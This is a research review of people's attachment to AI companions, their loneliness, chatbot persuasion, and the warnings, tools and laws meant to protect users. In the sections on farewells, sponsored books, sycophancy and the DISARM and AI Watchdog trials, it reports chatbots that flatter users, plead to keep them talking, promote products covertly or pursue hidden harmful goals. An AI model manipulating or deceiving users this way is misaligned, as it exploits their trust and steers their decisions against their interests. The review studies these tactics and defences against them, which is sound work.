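*Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) describes loneliness as an unwanted gap between the connection people want and the connection they have. Solitude is different because people may choose and enjoy it. The table distinguishes loneliness from related ideas, using the example of a nurse who has moved to a new city and works nights.

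| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Having less connection than one wants | She has nobody to eat with after a shift |
| Anthropomorphism | Attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine | She thinks her companion app misses her |
| Parasocial relationship | A one-sided bond with a media figure | She feels close to a podcast host who has never heard of her |
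| Companionship | Lasting company and mutual support | She and a colleague help each other through night shifts |
| Attachment | A lasting bond with a figure who is sought for closeness, comfort and security and whose absence distresses | She rings her sister whenever something frightens her |

A chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any one row. Unlike the podcast host, it answers her. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) points out that people and chatbots can influence each other and have frequent, varied conversations, as people in close relationships do. But the support isn't mutual, because the chatbot has no bad shifts for her to help with.

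The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later applied it to adult couples. An attachment figure has four functions, and each may have an equivalent in a person's relationship with a chatbot.

| Function | With a parent | With a chatbot | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | A child stays nearby | The nurse turns to it first when she is upset | A habit triggered by notifications |
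| Safe haven | A frightened child seeks comfort | Telling it about a patient's death calms her | Distraction, which a film could provide |
| Secure base | A child explores, knowing the parent is there | She goes to a party alone, knowing she can talk to it afterwards | Useful advice about parties |
| Separation distress | A child cries when the parent leaves | She grieves when the company shuts it down | Annoyance at losing a tool |

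A good way to tell attachment from usefulness is to ask whether the user would accept a substitute. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* notes that an equally capable assistant may not feel like the same companion. A programmer whose coding agent breaks down will happily switch to another company's agent, but someone attached to a character won't want a different one, even if it is just as clever.

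### Whether people become attached to chatbots

Impram, Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they concluded people form personally meaningful connections, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They instead see a wide range of involvement.

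Part of the problem is that researchers often don't measure the four functions. The AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants, has 15 items on emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral concern. The emotional closeness items overlap with two of the functions, closeness and the safe haven, but someone could score highly in all three areas of the scale without using the chatbot as a secure base. Dagnino and colleagues mention a study that took people's feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond, though a person who can't finish an essay without AI might choose the same word.

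Julian De Freitas, whose team studied manipulative farewells, argues that AI companions are unusually strong triggers of attachment. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, also presents attachment science as the best framework for explaining these bonds. The argument is plausible because people tend to attach to figures who are available and responsive, and a chatbot answers within seconds at any hour. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* adds that a romantic chatbot can constantly affirm its user without the conflicts and competing needs of a human partner.

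Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's words can create closeness quickly. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, 2026) found that people felt closer to an AI than to a human partner after emotional exchanges, but only when they believed the AI was human. Closeness evidently depends on what people believe about the sender as well as on the messages. Feeling close after a first conversation also does not show that a lasting bond will form.

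The best evidence for attachment comes from people who have lost an AI companion. Business Insider reported in 2023 that users of one app grieved for their AI lovers when the app abruptly shut down. Such grief is hard to explain as annoyance at losing a tool, especially if people could have moved to a similar app. However, it corresponds to only one of the four functions of attachment. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, also finds that the evidence doesn't establish a clinical disorder.

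The two sides disagree less than they seem to. De Freitas's argument is about what these products trigger in people, while Impram and colleagues ask what studies have proved, and a product could trigger attachment in some users before anyone had measured it properly. Researchers could test for attachment by giving long-term users a mildly stressful task, such as preparing a speech, then randomly assigning them to talk to their own companion, to an equally capable but unfamiliar chatbot, or to nobody. If their own companion calmed them much more than the unfamiliar one did, it would be acting as a safe haven.

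### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report trials of how feelings towards a chatbot develop. They varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship through behaviour such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing that it was invested in the user.

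They did this by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, the steering vector $v$, to shift those numbers towards relationship-seeking replies:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the original internal state of the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, $h'$ is the altered state and $\lambda$ is the dose. A dose of 1 gave the warmest chatbot, −1 gave the coldest, and 0 left the model unchanged. Two other versions had doses of 0.5 and −0.5. Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, the vector kept working when users asked the chatbot to change its manner.

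In the larger trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly decided whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

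The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones in the four-week trial. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
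| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5. People liked the warmest version less, perhaps because its emotional displays seemed excessive for a machine. Kirk and colleagues also used an AI judge to score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking behavior, and newer models scored higher. The median 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, so commercial chatbots seem to have been approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

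The warm versions' lead in engagement over the cold ones fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 points in the twentieth. People had grown slightly tired of the warm chatbots and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A company that trains its model on first impressions, as is usual in RLHF, would therefore overestimate how much people enjoy warmth in the long run.

Sadness at the end of the week, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, while the feeling of being understood fell by about 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer versions.

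After four weeks, people who had talked to the warm chatbots scored no better than those who had talked to the cold ones on combined measures of emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) and social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Warm chatbots improved people's mood more than cold ones did right after a conversation, but by only 2.5 points, and this benefit shrank over the month.

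Everyone in the four-week trial talked to a chatbot, so these results show that warmth added no measurable health benefit, but not whether the conversations themselves had an effect. Kirk and colleagues also compared these participants with people who had a single session, though they hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. In that comparison, a month of personal conversations made no difference to emotional health, while a month of political ones seemed to improve it. If this is right, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics mainly because they missed this improvement, rather than because the conversations harmed them.

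Besides warmth, the vector increased sycophancy, which rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5 in the researchers' tests. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but its warm chatbots probably still flattered people more, so flattery may explain some of the attachment.

### Growing sadder to stop while enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as an early sign of wanting without liking, which Berridge and Robinson observed in drug addiction. They count ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as liking, and sadness that the conversations were over as wanting. Excitement also fades as a good friendship deepens, but friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood over time.

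The resemblance to addiction is only partial. People still found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones at the end of the month, so their liking had declined but not disappeared. The study also measured wanting with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which someone could agree with without craving more conversations.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the chatbot and a daily routine that paid £12 an hour. Losing the routine could help explain why sadness rose in every group, but not why it was greater with warm chatbots. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so participants could not show that they wanted the chatbot by opening it more often.

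The choice to say goodbye is better evidence, because it took time and earned no extra pay. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, although participants were again not randomly assigned to the two trials. Those who said goodbye had rated their sadness at 66 on average, compared with 36 for those who just left, so the choice seems to reflect feeling, though politeness could explain some of the goodbyes.

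The researchers also looked at how each person's ratings changed.

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They call it a sign of "dependency formation" that 23% of people had rising sadness and falling liking. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it is below the 28% or so we would expect if the two changes were unrelated. Liking fell for 41% of people and sadness rose for 68% ($0.41 \times 0.68 \approx 0.28$).

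The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The share of people who showed this pattern was roughly 4 percentage points higher among those who talked to a warm chatbot than among those who talked to a cold one. It was about 9 points higher among people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot than among those who discussed politics with a cold one. Researchers could test whether these people really wanted the chatbot by letting them use it freely for another month and offering them an optional time limit, as in the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

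### Confiding in a chatbot

People who tell a friend about their troubles usually feel better and grow closer to that friend. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse among users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. The study surveyed 1,131 people, more than 230 of whom also shared their chats, totaling over 400,000 messages.

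People who were more willing to share sensitive information with their AI companions tended to have lower well-being. Intense use was also associated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to turn to, especially if they used the chatbots mainly for companionship. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, some heavy users were doing well, including people who took pride in their use or found it meaningful.

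The researchers suggest that confiding in a chatbot may not help because the chatbot can't share anything personal in return. It is also possible that people with more troubles have more to confide. Someone whose marriage is collapsing will tell a chatbot more than someone whose week was uneventful, and will be less happy whether or not the chatbot helps.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned who discussed personal matters, and the two groups' emotional health barely differed. This suggests that much of the link between confiding and low well-being comes from who chooses to confide, at least for ordinary adults who chat for a few minutes a day. The trial doesn't rule out a larger effect on isolated people who spend hours on Character.AI.

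The month-long trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI came closer to everyday use because participants chose how long they talked, although the researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review that appears to describe this trial, reports more loneliness and emotional reliance with heavy or emotionally expressive use, but also some short-term relief. Neither trial can show how two hours of conversation a night would affect someone who wouldn't have chosen it.

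### Attachment anxiety

Psychologists call people securely attached if they are comfortable with closeness in relationships, and avoidant if they keep their distance. People with high attachment anxiety fear rejection and want a lot of reassurance, so they might be especially drawn to a chatbot that never rejects anyone.

*People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a survey by Shupeng Heng and Ziwan Zhang of 504 Chinese adults who had used conversational AI. People with more attachment anxiety reported stronger emotional bonds with the AI and more problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut back. Anxiety strongly predicted problematic use among people who tended to anthropomorphize AI, but there was no significant link among those who didn't. The researchers measured this tendency with statements like "I think AI is alive".

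This makes sense, because reassurance is worth more from someone who could have withheld it. A person who regards the chatbot as software has little reason to feel accepted by it. The order could also be reversed, with people coming to see the AI as more alive because they have spent many nights talking to it. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* similarly notes that attachment insecurity may come before heavy use, develop alongside it, or share a cause with it.

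In Heng and Zhang's survey, anthropomorphism moderates the link between two things that people reported about themselves. To show that anxious people are more vulnerable to a chatbot, a study needs to test whether the effect of randomly assigned AI use depends on attachment anxiety. Researchers could measure attachment anxiety and then randomly assign people to warm or cold chatbots. If warmth increased sadness or reliance more in anxious people, especially those who thought of AI as human-like, the survey's explanation would look much stronger.

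Other research suggests that chatbots also attract people who aren't anxious. Ciriello and colleagues surveyed 277 people who used AI companions. Among securely attached users, the lonelier ones felt less intimacy with their companion. Among users who were avoidant, or who swung between wanting closeness and withdrawing from it, the lonelier ones felt more intimacy. Results for anxious users were mixed.

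An avoidant person might like an AI companion because it offers closeness without requiring any in return. In Lin and Hou (2026), *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, one of seven students interviewed admitted that ChatGPT might be "a crutch" that spared them from being vulnerable with another person. Securely attached students described it as a tool for sorting out their thoughts before or alongside talking to a partner. Seven interviews are too few to do more than illustrate this idea, and the students had classified their own attachment styles.

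### Teenagers and young adults

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who had reported more loneliness than those who hadn't, but Gallup's researchers warn that their data can't show why. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low in quality. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

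*Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (Horváth, 2026) describes a study of nearly 40,000 Canadian pupils, more than a fifth of whom had asked AI for emotional support or advice. Emotional difficulties at a clinical level were twice as common among these pupils as among the others. The gap shrank but didn't vanish when the researchers accounted for loneliness and other background factors. They suspect it exists more because children who are already struggling turn to chatbots than because chatbots cause the difficulties.

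The results are different when researchers ask about AI use in general. Spark and Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study in which the teenagers who didn't use AI were the most isolated and had raised levels of loneliness, anxiety and sadness. Frequent users who kept to clear limits had the strongest social lives, while a small group who gave AI human roles used it in the riskiest ways. The non-users were also the poorest group, which might explain both their isolation and why they didn't use AI. Using a chatbot for chemistry homework is very different from using it as a girlfriend, so researchers will learn little about either from a survey that combines them.

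Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, so their results may not apply to a thirteen-year-old who is still learning how friendships work. Teenagers may also be less likely to hear a second opinion. Horváth reports a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which about a fifth had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two-thirds of them had told nobody.

### Why some studies find less loneliness and others more

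Several studies have found that AI can relieve loneliness. Ciriello and colleagues cite research by De Freitas and colleagues, lasting up to a week, in which AI companions eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Ciriello and colleagues also cite findings that short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness and anxiety among university students, and that frequent use of smart speakers reduced loneliness among older people living alone.

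Longer studies are less encouraging. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to use them more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. Following people over time helps show which change came first, but another event, such as a divorce, could still increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

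The short and long studies could both be right. Suppose the nurse rates her loneliness at 60 out of 100 before talking to her companion and 50 afterwards. If the conversations gradually replace meals with colleagues, her usual level might rise by two points a week. After eight weeks she would start each conversation at 76 and finish at 66. Each conversation would still reduce her loneliness by 10 points, but she would finish it lonelier than she was before she first used the companion.

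The answer also depends on what people would otherwise have done. The companion helps the nurse if she would have sat alone. But if she would have phoned her sister and felt 20 points better, the companion leaves her 10 points worse off that evening.

| Study | Comparison | Period | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Talking to a person, among others | Up to a week | Eased about as much as by a person |
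| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold chatbot | Four weeks | No clear difference in social health |
| Study described by Moen | The same people at different times | 12 months | Higher with more use |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Two weeks | Lower without AI |

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly tested what everyday AI use replaces. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks for a randomly chosen half and for one day for the rest. The two-week block reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased the number of people participants interacted with in person by 0.18. It didn't significantly change their mood or general well-being.

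The effect is small, and participants knew they had given up AI, so some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. But loneliness was still lower two weeks after the block ended, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

Attachment is unlikely to explain this result. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI, they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions instead. An assistant might therefore make people slightly lonelier just by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone they knew, even if its manner is cold.

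The effect was larger for people who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer, but not for those who used it more each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. But their participants mostly had other people to ask. Someone who is housebound might have no one to talk to for two weeks. A fair trial for housebound people would compare an AI companion with a weekly call from a volunteer and with nothing, and would run long enough to see whether they stopped seeking other company.

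## Whether warnings, training and legal limits protect people

Giving up AI for two weeks made people slightly less lonely, but few will give up a useful tool permanently. Companies and lawmakers have mostly tried to make AI safer to use. Each protection is based on a different assumption about the user's weakness.

| Protection | Weakness it assumes |
|---|---|
| A label saying "this is an AI" | People don't know what they are talking to |
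| A statement of the AI's purpose | People don't know that someone wants to change their minds |
| Practice at spotting tactics | People lack the skill |
| Warnings during a conversation | People don't use the skill at the right moment |
| Time limits and fewer notifications | People can't stick to their own plans |
| Bans on certain designs | Nobody can expect people to resist |

### Labels that say "AI"

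Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by almost 10 points out of 100 on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Only 31% of participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the result can't be explained by readers already assuming that it was AI-written.

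Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their minds because of it.

In a live conversation, labelling a chatbot as AI usually adds no protection against persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent one. At least 98% of each group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one.

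People who use companion apps also know that the character is software. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them. They worry that repeated reminders could make an isolated person feel more alone. This is a hypothesis rather than a trial result, but there is also little evidence that reminders prevent attachment.

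### Stating the AI's purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. These participants also argued back more and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot.

A less specific warning can also reduce AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were told that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may present only one side. Warnings cut the change in political attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take had no measurable additional effect.

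General trust in AI didn't fall significantly, so the warning evidently didn't turn people against it. But every chatbot in these two studies argued for a position, and some of the arguments were presumably good. People may have discounted the good ones along with the bad.

Warnings did much less in two other settings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles, picked at random, were "sponsored".

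| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be chance. Readers may have seen little reason to resist, since a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other. When offered a dollar instead of the book, all the groups kept their books at similar rates. But after they learned the details of the promotion, about 5 percentage points fewer of those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs, even in the group that had seen the labels.

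In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about flattery. They asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict, and the chatbot always took their side. Some participants saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. These participants trusted the chatbot slightly less and thought it less objective than those who saw no banner, but they felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The trial can't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

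Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, which the banner didn't change. Another, simpler reason may be that a banner doesn't supply the other side of a personal dispute. A man who has quarrelled with his sister has only his own account of it, whereas someone who hears a one-sided case for a housing policy can often think of the opposing arguments.

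### Practice at spotting tactics

Psychological inoculation exposes people to weak examples of manipulative tactics so that they recognise stronger ones later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users.

Training can improve people's judgement or merely make them more suspicious. Suppose people rate true claims at 5 and false ones at 4 on a seven-point scale of believability. If training lowers the rating for false claims to 3 and leaves true ones at 5, people have become better at telling them apart. If both ratings fall by a point, people have only become more suspicious, and they will be more likely to reject good advice as well as bad.

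Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without causing general distrust. They also cite five studies in which people got better at recognising emotional manipulation, but got better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, based their training on 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. They taught people about 13 groups of persuasive tactics, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and explained that using such a tactic doesn't by itself make a claim false. In their experiment with 749 Americans, belief in true claims stayed the same. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with training than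 without it, which could be chance. For unfamiliar claims, the gap was 0.42 points wider, a significant improvement.

The added reminder may matter. When Guo and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the tactics without the reminder, the model became less likely to accept true claims and no better at rejecting false ones. Nobody knows whether people would make the same mistake in a conversation, because this experiment used short written claims and most research on inoculation has used posts, headlines and videos.

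### Warnings during a conversation

Two tools from 2026 flag manipulative tactics as they appear. AI Watchdog, published in August, is an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks when a separate AI model detects manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it in their experiment on planning a trip and a work presentation, with five groups of 30 people. The chatbot used a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 replies, such as praising a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its neighbour.

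| Protection | Manipulative replies flagged by users | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Of the people who saw it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of people without protection. But those who saw it flagged hardly any more replies and reported no greater awareness of manipulation. Having to write an answer gave no detectable extra benefit, perhaps because it distracted people from the task. With 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed moderate differences between the versions.

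People may have followed less advice because the warnings made them wary of everything. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector raised about four false alarms per person over 18 replies that the researchers had meant to be harmless. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only where the chatbot was steering people, so the trial can't show whether people also rejected honest suggestions. Manipulation is probably rarer in everyday use than in the trial, where ten of the 28 replies were manipulative, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

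DISARM, a warning system published in October by Smith and colleagues, shows users why a chatbot's reply may be manipulative. After the chatbot's third reply, it displays a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tags suspect replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users can open a reply to see the highlighted phrase, the tactic and the motive it may serve. In a trial, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone towards risky investments. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

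DISARM users rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, against 4.30). They also said they were less likely to act on it, though the trial didn't track what they did afterwards. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28.4% argued with what it had said.

The 78% comes from unusually favourable conditions. The chatbot planned which tactic to use before writing each reply, and DISARM read that plan instead of having to detect the tactic in the text. A company selling such a tool would have no access to the plans of another company's chatbot. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier agreed with human readers barely more often than chance, and the two human readers agreed only moderately with each other.

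Everyone in the trial also used a manipulative chatbot, so it doesn't show how people treat honest advice when a tool has warned them. General trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but DISARM users lost more of their belief that assistants have users' interests at heart, which is one sign of wider suspicion. A better test would give half the participants an honest chatbot, let the tool make its usual mistakes, and count how much good advice they rejected.

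### Limits and cues

Warnings won't help a student who stays up talking to a chatbot when she already knows she should go to bed. In a social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who could set their own daily limits reduced their use by 16%, which is good evidence that such tools help when people want them.

Removing cues has mixed effects. In a field experiment published in 2019, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues varied how often people's phones delivered notifications. People who got them in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones, while people who got none felt more anxious about missing something. This suggests that a companion app should let users schedule its messages, not just turn them off. But the experiment tested ordinary phone notifications, and people may find it harder to wait for messages from a character they love.

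### What the law requires

More than 30 US states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed laws by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Ten of the new laws have provisions for minors. A White House executive order discourages burdensome state AI laws but exempts child safety, which gave states a reason to concentrate on children.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The table compares some of the duties in these laws and proposals with the evidence.

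| Duty | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | EU; New York; California, if they might think otherwise | Trials found no measurable effect on persuasion or flattery |
| Repeat this every three hours | New York; California, for known minors | Little direct evidence, and possible harm to isolated users |
| Suggest a break | California, for known minors; China's draft, after two hours | Limits that people choose can work, but a reminder is a weaker measure |

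These labels may still be worth having. People have a right to know what they are talking to, and a label could matter more when a chatbot imitates a person convincingly. But lawmakers shouldn't expect labels to make people harder to persuade. There is better evidence for statements of purpose, which Article 50 doesn't require. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. They add that regulators would need to check statements of purpose, because a company could lie about its aims.

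Regulators and courts have also begun to act against addictive design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications broke the Digital Services Act, partly because users could easily dismiss its screen-time tools. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. Both cases concern social media, where the evidence on compulsive use is older than it is for AI systems.

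Most lawsuits over chatbots have been filed after someone died. JCOTS counted five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI by November 2025, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that Google and an AI company had settled a Florida mother's suit over her son's suicide. The settlement leaves open whether the chatbot's design caused his death.

JCOTS recommends legislation despite the lack of causal evidence, because some of the harms are extreme and companies hold most of the data that could establish whether there is a causal link. It also wants lawmakers to review each law's effects after passing it, which is sensible because so many of the measures are untested.

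### Whether to restrict what adults can choose

Some people object to legal limits because they think adults should be free to use a product that others consider bad for them. A widower who enjoys talking to an affectionate character every evening knows that it is software and may have nobody else to talk to. A law that made the character cold, or interrupted it with reminders, would replace his judgment about how to spend his evenings with a legislator's. Calling him an addict to justify the law might also make him feel less in control.

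The usual reply is that manipulative design has already reduced his freedom. If the character pleads with him whenever he says goodnight, the company is interfering with his decision to stop, and a ban on pleading would protect that decision. This reply is convincing for features that work against what users themselves want. In the experiments on farewells, hinting to people that they would miss something kept them chatting, and enjoyment didn't explain why. Banning such hints would take away very little that anyone values, and the ban has more direct experimental support than a reminder every three hours.

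The reply is much weaker for features such as memory or warmth, which many people want and some overuse. Banning them would deprive the widower of what he likes about the product to protect someone else. For adults, a better rule would let users turn these features off easily, and perhaps make the more cautious setting the default. The case for outright limits is stronger for children, who are less able to judge what they are agreeing to.

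Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that a protective monitor like theirs adds a second layer of persuasion, since theirs changed people's choices without making them more aware of why. The monitor also has to read every message, so whoever ran it could learn which users are easiest to steer. They therefore want the software to run on the user's own device, with independent auditors checking what it does.
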